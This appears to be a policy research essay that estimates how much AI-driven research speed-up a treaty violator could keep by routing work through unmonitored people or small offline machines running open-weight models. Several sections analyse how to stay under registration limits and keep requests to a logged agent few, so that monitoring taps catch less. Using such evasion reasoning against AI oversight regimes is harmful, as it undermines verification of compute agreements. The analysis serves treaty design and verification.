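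Two of the three models that Si and colleagues tested also stopped improving early, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. Running hundreds of ideas is therefore less valuable than it sounds, and a person who tried only the 50 most promising might lose less than one would expect from the raw numbers.

### Forty person-years, more or less

If each of the 800 pretraining ideas took people 100 hours, the total would be 80,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that's 40 years of work for one person or two years for a team of 20. The training runs would take a little over four hours if all 80 runs in each round happened at once, which would require 640 chips. Writing the code and waiting for chips would add time, but far less than two years.

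That comparison is only a rough guide, because the 43 researchers had a much bigger job. They had to build experiments from a written proposal, choose comparisons, analyze the results and write a paper. The automated system started with a working program and a single score to improve, and it did not have to explain anything. Between 9 and 31 percent of its pretraining ideas, depending on the model, also needed no new code, only changes to existing settings that a person could make in minutes.

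Suppose a competent researcher with the same working program needed four hours per idea instead of 100. Then 800 ideas would take 3,200 hours, and a team of 20 would finish in four weeks. The true figure for this kind of work is probably closer to four hours than to 100, though nobody has measured it. For a new training method that needs its own software, 100 hours could easily be too low.

Even with the lower figure, people would be the bottleneck. A site with 16 H100-class chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could run two of these small tests at a time. It would finish all 800 in about a week if it ran day and night, but the 20 researchers would need four weeks to prepare them. If each idea took 100 hours, the chips would be idle almost all the time. A cheater would therefore gain little from getting more hidden chips, at least for small tests.

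### Typing is a small part of the delay

People read and write far more slowly than AI models. Brysbaert (2024) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English nonfiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) measured about 168,000 volunteers, who typed 52 words a minute on average. The fastest tenth exceeded about 78, and Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* mentions a few above 120. These volunteers were copying short sentences, and people type more slowly when they have to think of what to write.

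Models write in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures AI models, gives the speed of Claude Fable 5.1 as 62.2 tokens a second on its page *Claude Fable 5.1*, or about 2,800 words a minute. That is 12 times as fast as an average person reads and 54 times as fast as they type. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can be up to 30 percent faster than its predecessor, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 140 times reading speed.

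None of these ratios measures the slowdown, because an agent produces much text that nobody would need to read or type, such as its reasoning and failed attempts. A person can read a 2,000-word plan in under nine minutes. Typing a 1,000-line program, at 40 characters a line, takes about two and a half hours at the average speed. Together, the reading and typing would take less than three of the 103 hours in the human trial.

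The other 100 hours included understanding the idea, finding out why the code didn't work, running the experiments and writing up the results. Agents do much of this at their own speed, so most of the lost speed comes from giving up the agent's debugging and analysis. The agent could save people some of that time by supplying finished code with the plan, but the code would then go through the tap too, giving an inspector more to recognize.

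### What happens to the results

Researchers seldom carry out their first plan unchanged. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reconstructs eight projects in detail, and in each one a specific result or paper caused the decisive change. One team wanted a model to describe tables of data in sentences after seeing only a few hundred examples. The team noticed that the model could easily learn to copy facts from that few examples, but not to write good sentences. So they kept the copying part of their design and replaced the sentence-writing part with a language model that could already write. Their first plan, written before they had any results, didn't include that replacement.

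Careful reading is a poor substitute for results here too. Li and Chen gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and a rewritten version that nobody had tested. Reading only the text, the judge rated the untested version higher in ten pairs. Letting the judge look up related papers didn't solve the problem.

The automated system's results give some idea of how much a project loses without feedback. The best of Claude Sonnet 4.5's first 50 post-training ideas, produced before the models had seen any results, reached 60.4 percent accuracy. The later search reached 69.4 percent, so the first batch achieved 58 percent of the full improvement over the starting point. In pretraining, the first batch achieved only 16 percent of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5's best early idea lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.237, while the later search lowered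 it to 3.141.

Part of the later gain came from trying more ideas rather than from learning from earlier ones. To separate the two effects, Si and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same number of pretraining attempts, up to 240, with and without feedback. The version with feedback pulled ahead as soon as it had results to learn from, and it stayed ahead. In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues found that the agents at Anthropic had similar trouble with ideas drawn up in advance.

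A cheater's staff can take each result back to the logged agent and ask for a better plan. This lets the agent learn from the experiment, but the log will then contain a description of the result as well as the plan, and the operator must produce both if an inspector asks. A project with ten rounds would leave at least ten such exchanges in the log. These are harder to pass off as idle speculation than a plan alone, because somebody evidently ran the experiment.

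Alternatively, a person can interpret the result and choose the next step without the agent. This adds nothing to the log, but the project then depends on that person's judgment and working hours, unless a small offline system helps. An agent could prepare for this by writing a plan with instructions for each possible outcome, but the plan would quickly become unmanageable, since three possible outcomes at each of five steps make 243 paths. The plan also can't cover surprising results, which are often the ones that improve an idea most.

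As a compromise, a team might work alone for a month at a time and consult the agent only when stuck, which would keep logged requests few. But the agent would then receive a dozen results a year, while the automated system received up to 80 in a single round.

### The usual division of labor, reversed

People who work with coding agents normally do most of the planning and leave most of the execution to the AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in transcripts of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

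A typical session had about four exchanges. For each prompt, Claude took around ten actions and produced 2,400 words on average. An average person would need ten minutes to read this and about 47 minutes to type it. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt.

A cheater who has people carry out an AI's plans gives up much of the speed the AI could provide, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher needs 40 hours to plan a project and 100 hours to carry it out. If an AI carried out the researcher's plan instantly, the project would take 40 hours instead of 140, making it 3.5 times as fast. If the AI instantly supplied the plan and the researcher carried it out, the project would still take 100 hours, making it only 1.4 times as fast. Even that speedup assumes the AI's plan is as good as the one the researcher would have written.

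These sessions are an imperfect guide to AI research because they cover all kinds of coding and data work. People may also make most of the planning decisions because they know what they want, not because Claude would plan badly. Anthropic left out automated sessions with no person involved, where agents presumably make far more of the decisions. The data do show that the execution work that people usually hand to Claude is substantial, and a cheater's staff would have to do it themselves.

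The staff would also need expertise. In Anthropic's data, sessions with novices had a confirmed success 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. These users had an agent to write the code. Someone who has to carry out a research plan alone probably needs more expertise, and the participants in the 2025 trial were published researchers. A cheater would therefore be using people who could do AI research anyway, and the plan would help only to the extent that the agent's idea was better than what they would have tried themselves.

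### Where a plan alone is worth most

That difference could still be large when an idea is very good and easy to test. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's best post-training result beat every student in the Stanford class. By the second round, the model had found that a simpler version of the standard training algorithm, without two of its usual corrections, worked better on this problem. It then carefully adjusted the settings. The program already supported the simpler version, so a person could have made the change in minutes and kept almost all of the benefit.

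But finding that idea required the results of about a hundred attempts. An agent that had to choose one plan at the start could not have reliably picked the winner. Si and colleagues also tried training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that score well. This improved the average idea but not the best one. By the end of the pretraining experiment, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two safe suggestions. Si and colleagues also didn't check whether the winning ideas from either problem would help larger models.

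Some plans need less testing because a reader can check the reasoning. Li and Chen mention direct preference optimization, a popular way to train a model on people's choices between answers. Its inventors showed mathematically that they could skip the separate model other methods used to score the answers. A good researcher can check such a derivation with pencil and paper before writing any code. If an agent supplied one, the cheater would get most of the derivation's value from a single logged reply. Experiments would still have to show that the method worked well in practice.

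Advice at the right moment could also help a team with little use of the AI. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview often improved on researchers' poor next steps, and one such suggestion might save a team weeks of work in the wrong direction. But the team would have to recognize when it needed advice.

Human delays matter less when the experiment is slow. If a test takes 25 minutes and a person needs an eight-hour day to prepare the next one, each cycle takes about 20 times as long as the test alone. If the test takes a month, the same day of preparation adds about 3 percent. Large training runs are this slow, so a project in its final stages could rely on people without losing much time. Those runs also need the most chips, so they are the hardest to hide.

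The most valuable plan would contain a breakthrough. By figures Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer was worth about 21 months of average progress. If an agent gave a cheater an idea that good, the cheater could spend half a year carrying it out by hand and still be more than a year ahead. Today's models are much better at incremental improvements than at finding such ideas, and a cheater who gives up fast experiments loses the most on incremental work.

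## How much AI research can small offline machines do?

Staff who carry out a logged agent's plans lose its help with code and results. A model on a small offline system can restore some of that help, and its output doesn't pass through a monitoring tap. The quality of the help depends on the machine. A server with eight data-center chips can now run a model about six months behind the best public ones, while the models that a single gaming card can run are probably 10 to 22 months behind. Small machines can also run many useful experiments, but they can't show whether the results hold for very large models.

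### Memory decides which model a machine can run

To run a language model, a computer needs to hold all the model's parameters in memory that the processor can reach quickly. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Owners of small machines often round the parameters to about half a byte each, which shrinks this model to about 16 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. The machine also needs memory for the text an agent is working on, which can take several gigabytes on a long task.

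Memory speed limits how fast the model writes. For each token, the processor has to read every parameter the model uses, so the top speed for a single agent is the memory speed divided by the size of those parameters. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second. A 16-gigabyte model therefore can't write more than about 112 tokens a second on it, and real speeds are lower.

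| Machine | Memory | Memory speed | Rough size limit at half a byte per parameter | Top speed with a 16 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top MacBook Pro laptop | 128 GB | 600 GB/s | 200 billion parameters | 38 tokens/s |
| Desktop with one RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 40 billion parameters | 112 tokens/s |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 27,000 GB/s | 1.1 trillion parameters | 1,700 tokens/s |

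The laptop can hold a much larger model than the gaming card, but it runs a model that fits on both at a third of the speed. The server's top speed is the least realistic of the three, because its eight chips have to exchange partial results for every token.

Many newer models avoid part of the speed problem by using only some of their parameters for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Alibaba released two models of similar size in April 2025: Qwen3-32B, which uses all its parameters for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 67 percent and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 62 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs almost as much memory, but the processor reads only about a tenth as much per token.

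### The lag on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with one RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be somewhat longer on real work.

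That estimate is now more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has no newer one for consumer hardware. We can make a rough update from Epoch AI's May 2026 scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to fit on the gaming card if each parameter is stored in half a byte, scored 145 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April 2025. By these scores, the small model was at least ten months behind, but the margin of error is wide (141 to 151 for the Qwen model), so the true lag could be several months shorter.

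The lag could also be much longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, in roughly 18 months. The largest open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's count, which puts the RTX 5090 about 22 months behind the best closed models. Osman founded a company in this field and was arguing that local machines are improving quickly, so the forecast probably isn't too pessimistic.

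A gaming card might give a cheater a capable research assistant or one that saves no time overall, depending on whether the gap is 10 or 22 months. Ten months before December 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the nine agents that beat two researchers. Twenty-two months before December 2026, in early 2025, AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down in METR's trial.

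Benchmarks with short questions probably overstate how well small models would do at research, because research agents do a lot of long, multi-step reasoning. The investor Tunguz reports that local models matched cloud models on 71 percent of queries in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2023, but adds that this kind of reasoning still needs the cloud.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, when the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, a model ten months behind can handle one of about three and a half hours, and a model 22 months behind can handle one of about 45 minutes. With the weaker models, someone would have to divide the work into pieces, check each one and put them together, which uses up some of the time the AI saves.

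### The best open-weight models need a server

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than the ones that fit on a gaming card. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model had first matched the score of each of the best open-weight models as of December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American model, was 177. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

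Other measures put open models further behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a gap of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can't easily tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the longer gap is probably the better guide to how open models would do on unfamiliar research.

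None of these lags applies to a laptop. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them per token. At half a byte per parameter, it fills about 550 gigabytes, which just fits in a server with eight H100s. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family as K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026). At the same precision, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory that MIRI's draft exempts from registration.

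The memory limit therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to run the largest open-weight models off the log. Rounding the parameters more heavily would shrink the model further. The rule also doesn't count ordinary memory, so a machine can keep some of the parameters there if its owner accepts that it will generate text much more slowly.

A server small enough to stay unregistered can therefore already run a strong research assistant. Ergo scores higher on Raschka's index than any closed model publicly available before June 2026, including Opus 4.6. If the longer lags on private benchmarks are more accurate, Ergo may be only as good as Opus 4.6 at research, or somewhat worse. Even then, a cheater with one such server could probably run agents comparable to those in Anthropic's experiment.

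### A hundred desktops and a data center

Suppose a cheater has 100 desktops with one RTX 5090 each, and each runs one agent that writes 60 tokens a second. Together they write about 520 million tokens a day:

100 × 60 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^8

A data center with 5,000 agents, each writing at the 62 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis gives for Claude Fable 5.1, produces about 27 billion tokens a day, roughly 50 times as many as the offline machines. The real totals would be lower because agents spend part of the day waiting for programs to run, but the ratio would be similar if agents in both places waited equally long.

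The cheater can narrow the gap by running several agents on each card. A processor can use each parameter it reads from memory for many agents at once, which is how data centers serve thousands of users cheaply. A local machine with a single user can't benefit from this, as Tunguz notes, but one running several agents can. Memory limits the number of agents, because each agent's working text takes up space and a 16-gigabyte model leaves at most 16 gigabytes free on a 32-gigabyte card. If four agents fit and each keeps its full speed, the 100 desktops write about 2.1 billion tokens a day, or a thirteenth of the data center's output.

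Even the lower figure comes to almost 390 million words a day. A person reading for eight hours at the average speed gets through about 114,000 words, so it would take about 3,400 people to read it all. The nine agents in Anthropic's experiment used a total of 800 hours of agent time, which 100 desktops could supply in one working day.

A covert project would therefore run short of good ideas and correct code long before it ran short of tokens. It could make up for some bad ideas by testing more ideas, but each test takes chip time. The project would also be hard to defend if anyone found it, because under MIRI's draft, machines that work together over a network count as one cluster, and 100 of these cards have 3,200 gigabytes of memory, two and a half times the draft's limit.

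### What agents have done with a few chips

It is hard to find a careful public test in which a local model proposes ideas, writes the code and runs the training on a single graphics card. The closest case is the automated search by Si and colleagues, which used small training tasks but ran them on data-center chips. They tried open-weight models in part of that work, but GPT-5 wrote the code.

One of the open-weight models was Qwen3-235B, which takes up about 118 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. The best of its 50 pretraining ideas lowered the small model's loss from 3.255 to 3.238, nearly the same as the 3.237 reached by Claude Opus 4.5's best early idea. In post-training, the best Qwen idea raised accuracy from 48.0 to only 50.2 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60.4 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair to Qwen, because the Claude models wrote the code for their own ideas.

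These results suggest that an open-weight model can match the best closed ones at proposing modest improvements on some problems but do far worse on others. A much smaller machine might now be enough. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scored 146 on Epoch AI's index, and the 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026 scored 145. If the index is a good guide to research ideas, the model needed for the same ability shrank in seven months from one that nearly fills a top laptop's memory to one that fits on a gaming graphics card. But nobody seems to have repeated the search with the smaller model, and the open-weight models didn't have to write the code.

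The experiments would take much longer on one card. Each pretraining test ran for 25 minutes on eight chips, which is 200 minutes of work for one H100. A single H100 would therefore need about 16 weeks to test all 800 ideas. An RTX 5090 performs roughly a fifth as many operations per second, so it would need nearly a year and a half. A site with 16 H100s would need about a week. A local agent could have the next program ready whenever a chip became free, so delays would more often come from waiting for chips than from waiting for people.

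### Many past inventions needed few chips

The best evidence on how much hardware experiments need comes from papers that introduced new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, or in their predecessors. For each method, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the capacity of the chips. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods.

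The transformer took little compute to develop. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The paper's experiments used about 4 × 10^19 operations. At 40 percent of full speed, one H100 would finish them in 28 hours, and an RTX 5090 would take between five and six days.

Some methods need many chips but little computation. ZeRO saves memory by dividing a model's parameters, and the other numbers that training keeps for each parameter, among many chips. Its development used hardware equal to about 50 H100s but required almost no model training. Nine of the 36 methods needed negligible computation. Several did the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a full model. Small sites may be good places to invent such methods only if the savings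 appear on a few chips.

According to Scher, half of the methods used less than about 10^21 operations in total. A server with eight H100s can do that much in less than four days at 40 percent of full speed. Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed experiments. Even if a team used ten times the published amount, the server would finish in a little over five weeks.

The 36 methods came from many groups, each with its own people and chips, and Barnett counted only successes that large developers later adopted. For every method on the list, other groups probably spent months on ideas that nobody uses. These figures therefore don't show that one small laboratory could have produced half of modern pretraining. A covert project with one server would be like one of the many groups, perhaps with a better supply of ideas from its agents.

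Research has also been using more computation. Among methods that required a meaningful amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the hardware used for all the methods grew about 2.1-fold. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices explain little of the growth. If both trends continued, a typical new method in 2028 would come from a site with about 1,000 H100s and use 10^24 operations, far more than a small offline system could handle.

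But researchers with plenty of chips may use more than they need. Barnett expects that under a strict limit they would run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that suit small machines. The list also leaves out post-training, which generally used much less computation than pretraining when Barnett wrote. The growth figures are therefore a better forecast of what companies will use than of what a careful cheater would need.

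### Methods whose benefits grow with scale

Results from a small test can be wrong for a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small transformers and measured how much more computation the models needed to do equally well. They also compared transformers with their predecessors, LSTMs.

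Small-scale experiments could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding estimates from other research for untested methods. Most individual changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The larger gains came from two changes whose value grew with the size of the training run: the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for choosing a model's size. An extrapolation to 2023 budgets attributes 88 percent of the explained gain to these two changes, measured on a logarithmic scale.

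The second change shows how small tests can mislead. In 2020, researchers led by Kaplan worked out a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Their rule put too much into the model, partly because they had tested small ones. In 2022, a team led by Hoffmann found that developers should increase both equally. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, so someone working only at that scale would have little reason to switch. At the amounts of computation used in 2023, the newer rule reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

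The gains from small improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. A covert project that finds ten small improvements in separate tests can't assume it will get the full benefit of all ten, and it needs more experiments to learn which ones still help when combined.

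People who build large models report the same difficulty. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leading AI researchers at Google, as saying that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might even make small models worse and large ones better. A team that could run only small experiments would discard such a method.

### How small is too small?

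Gundlach and colleagues measured their 7.9-fold gain at a level of performance that a transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations, which an RTX 5090 can do in about 12 seconds. They also cite an estimate that the transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as an LSTM at around 10^19 operations, which the same card can do in a day and a half. A cheater with one gaming card would have noticed an advantage that large.

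At 2023 budgets of about 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 350-fold. A cheater running a test a thousand times smaller would have identified the right method but underestimated its advantage by a factor of about ten. That error matters a lot when a team has to choose between several methods that each look 10 percent better, though it might not matter when one design is clearly better.

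A site with 16 H100s could run a test of 10^22 operations in about 18 days at 40 percent of full speed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, several thousand times more. The site could rule out many ideas that fail at moderately larger scales, but not those that fail only near the frontier. The cheater needs a much larger run for the final check, and other parties may be able to find or review that run.

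The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolations, and a different setup for the LSTMs could change them. They also didn't study reasoning models or reinforcement learning, which have produced much of the recent progress. Improvements in those areas might be easier or harder to find on small machines.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* accepts their finding but offers another explanation for it. Developers may have found methods that favor large runs because they were planning large runs. If a treaty kept everyone on small machines, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on them. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity, but no one has tested it on a whole research field.

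### How much do experiments limit progress?

Even a method that works at every size may take many experiments to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a simple model in which computation for experiments is the only input to better algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* measures how much algorithmic improvements increase what a given amount of training computation can achieve, and *E* is the computation available for experiments. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. The equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial.

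If *E* stops growing, progress continues but slows. Suppose β is 1 and algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year, about the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. With *E* frozen, algorithms would be about 4.8 times better after three years, instead of 43 times. A covert project would do worse because it would have to cut *E*. If λ is 0.5, going from 100,000 chips to 16 makes progress about 79 times slower, however good the agents are.

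The model probably underestimates what the cheater could do, because it leaves out the possibility that better researchers get more from each experiment. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is contestable. They tested one of its predictions on two families of language models, and the results were consistent with it but not decisive. Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established to what extent computation limits frontier research.

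Barnett's list shows that individual discoveries can take little compute, while the model by Whitfill and colleagues describes the pace of a whole field. Both can be right, because a small site could occasionally find something important and still progress much more slowly than a company that tests thousands of ideas at once. Agents help the site choose its experiments well, but they can't tell how an untested idea will behave in a large model.

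### Why the boundary moves

Small machines have become much more useful in recent years, mostly because models have improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop (2026)* reports that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best open-weight model it could run went from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The improvement was clearly large, though the article reads too much into a benchmark score when it calls this a 4.7-fold increase in intelligence. *The LLM Time Machine*, by jhammant, finds a similar rise on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The best model for 128 gigabytes scored about 35 in late 2023 and 86 in April 2026.

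Better chips also help, though less under an agreement that measures capacity in H100-equivalents. A faster chip uses up more of the allowance, so upgrading can't legally make an unregistered site much faster, but it can make the site cheaper, smaller and easier to power. *The Price of Progress (2025)* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

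A small site could eventually train a capable model as well as run one. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of full speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. One estimate is that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and Epoch AI now estimates about sixfold. At those rates, after three to five more years of progress, the site could train a model as good as GPT-5 in a year of continuous work. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the current rate and that the improvements work at the site's scale, which Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt.

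A halt would slow these gains considerably. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. Covert projects would have far fewer new papers and published models to build on, so they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves.

Small models also improve by training on the output of large ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on answers from its much larger R1 model. The result scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen's own version from four months earlier had scored 47. If developers can't train stronger large models, this source of improvement will eventually run out. But small models could keep learning from the best existing large ones after an agreement begins, perhaps for a year or two, judging by recent lags.

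A halt also can't remove models that people have already downloaded. An agreement that began in December 2026 would leave Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro in circulation, along with every smaller model released before then. If it began two years later and recent trends had continued, the models left on ordinary desktops could be as good as today's best, and a cheater would have less need for a server.

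## How much of the speed-up survives overall?

How much of the speed-up a cheater keeps depends on how long each research step takes and how much AI still helps with it. In the example below, full automation makes a project four times as fast. People who carry out a logged agent's plans keep about 5 percent of that gain. People with AI assistants on small offline systems keep about a third, but only 8 percent if their hardware makes experiments take twice as long.

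### A 100-day project

Amdahl's law also works for a project with several steps. Take the time people need for each step, divide it by the number of times faster that step becomes, and add up the results. As a formula:

speed multiplier = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃ + …)

Here *f* is a step's share of the original time and *s* is how many times faster it becomes.

Suppose people need 100 days for a project: 15 for ideas and planning, 40 for coding, 30 for experiments and 15 for interpretation. Full automation makes planning and interpretation 10 times faster and coding 20 times faster. Experiments become only 1.5 times faster, because agents can stop hopeless runs early and keep the chips busy at night but still have to wait for training runs to finish. If people carry out a logged agent's plans, only planning speeds up, again by 10 times. Offline assistants make planning 5 times faster, coding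 4 times faster and interpretation 2 times faster, but don't speed up experiments. Nobody has measured these speed-ups for a real project of this kind.

| Days per step | People alone | Full automation | People carry out AI plans | Offline assistants | Offline assistants, slow experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and planning | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding | 40 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
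| Experiments | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Interpretation | 15 | 1.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 86.5 | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Speed multiplier | 1 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.98 | 1.24 |
| Retained speed-up | 0% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 8% |

The retained speed-up is the share of full automation's gain over human research that remains after steps move to unlogged people or small offline computers. Full automation raises the multiplier from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Offline assistants raise it by 0.98, which is 33 percent of that gain.

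AI progress comes from many projects in a row, so the multiplier is a better measure than the days saved on a single project. In a year, one fully automated team would finish between 14 and 15 of these projects, a team with offline assistants about 7, a team carrying out AI plans about 4, and people without AI between 3 and 4. Counting days saved makes the cheater's position look better, because offline assistants save 49.5 of the 75 days that full automation saves, or 66 percent, and carrying out AI plans by hand saves 18 percent.

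### Slow experiments do the most damage

Under full automation, experiments take 20 of the 25 days. Instant coding would save only two more days. If agents couldn't speed up experiments at all, the project would take 35 days and the multiplier would fall from 4 to 2.9. If they made experiments three times faster, it would take 15 days and the multiplier would rise to 6.7.

Experiments also limit what offline assistants can achieve. An assistant that did all the other work instantly would still leave 30 days of experiments, so the multiplier could not exceed 3.3. If small hardware makes experiments take 2.65 times as long, the delay cancels out the time the offline assistants save, and the project takes 100 days again.

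The multiplier of 1.24 for slow experiments compares AI-assisted people on small hardware with unassisted people on ordinary hardware, who would need 100 days. Unassisted people on the same small hardware would need 130 days, so the assistants still make them 1.6 times as fast. A covert project with only a few chips can't choose ordinary hardware, so its leaders may find the assistants well worth having. But another government that wants to know how quickly the project is advancing should use 1.24.

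Faster planning makes almost no difference for people who carry out AI plans. An instant plan would cut the project from 86.5 days to 85. The quality of the plan matters far more. The calculation assumes that an AI's plan is as likely to work as one the researchers would have written. If it is 13.5 percent less likely to work, the gain disappears. If it is 50 percent more likely, the team reaches each success about 1.7 times as fast as people without AI. The trial with 43 researchers gives no reason to expect AI plans to work more often, since the AI's ideas lost their lead once people had carried them out, but it used a 2024 model.

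In the example, these people also run their experiments at normal speed. If they had to use small hardware too, the project would take 116.5 days, longer than it would take them with ordinary chips and no AI.

A cheater could combine the two methods by taking a plan from a logged agent and using offline assistants for the rest. That would take 49 days, only 1.5 days less than using offline assistants alone. A cheater with decent offline assistants therefore gains little speed by asking a logged agent for plans, unless the stronger model's ideas are much better. Asking also puts the plans on record.

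### Comparing the calculation with real projects

Anthropic's researchers estimated in March that AI made them about four times as productive. If that speed-up applied to the 70 days of planning, coding and interpretation in the example, and experiments took as long as before, the project would take 47.5 days and the multiplier would be 2.1. The 12-fold figure from the company's October polls would give 2.8. Both multipliers are well below the survey figures and close to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

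This is a weak test, because the division of the 100 days is invented and staff may have overestimated their own productivity. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also predicts that AI will raise research output by less than it raises staff productivity.

Biomedicine provides a more independent comparison. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports of AI speeding up individual research tasks and whole projects. One system took 8 minutes to write an encyclopedia-style article that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours, making it roughly 75 to 300 times as fast. But industry reports give a speed-up of only 1.3 to 2 times for early drug development as a whole.

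A protein-engineering project in the same review shows how a slow step can limit the overall speed-up. With AI's help, the project took six months, including shipping delays. People would have needed six to 12 months, so it was at most twice as fast. The team thought that continuous operation might cut the time to one or two weeks. Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, as biologists do, but they still have to wait for results.

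The calculation assumes that steps happen one after another, but a real team can write code for one project while another project's experiment runs. Whichever is scarcer, staff time or chip time, then limits how often projects finish. People alone need 70 days of staff time and 30 days of chip time per project, so they finish one every 70 days. Full automation finishes one every 20 days, which is 3.5 times as fast. The multipliers for the other cases become 1.24 for hand-carried plans, 2.3 for offline assistants, and 1.17 for offline assistants with slow experiments. All of these are close to the original figures.

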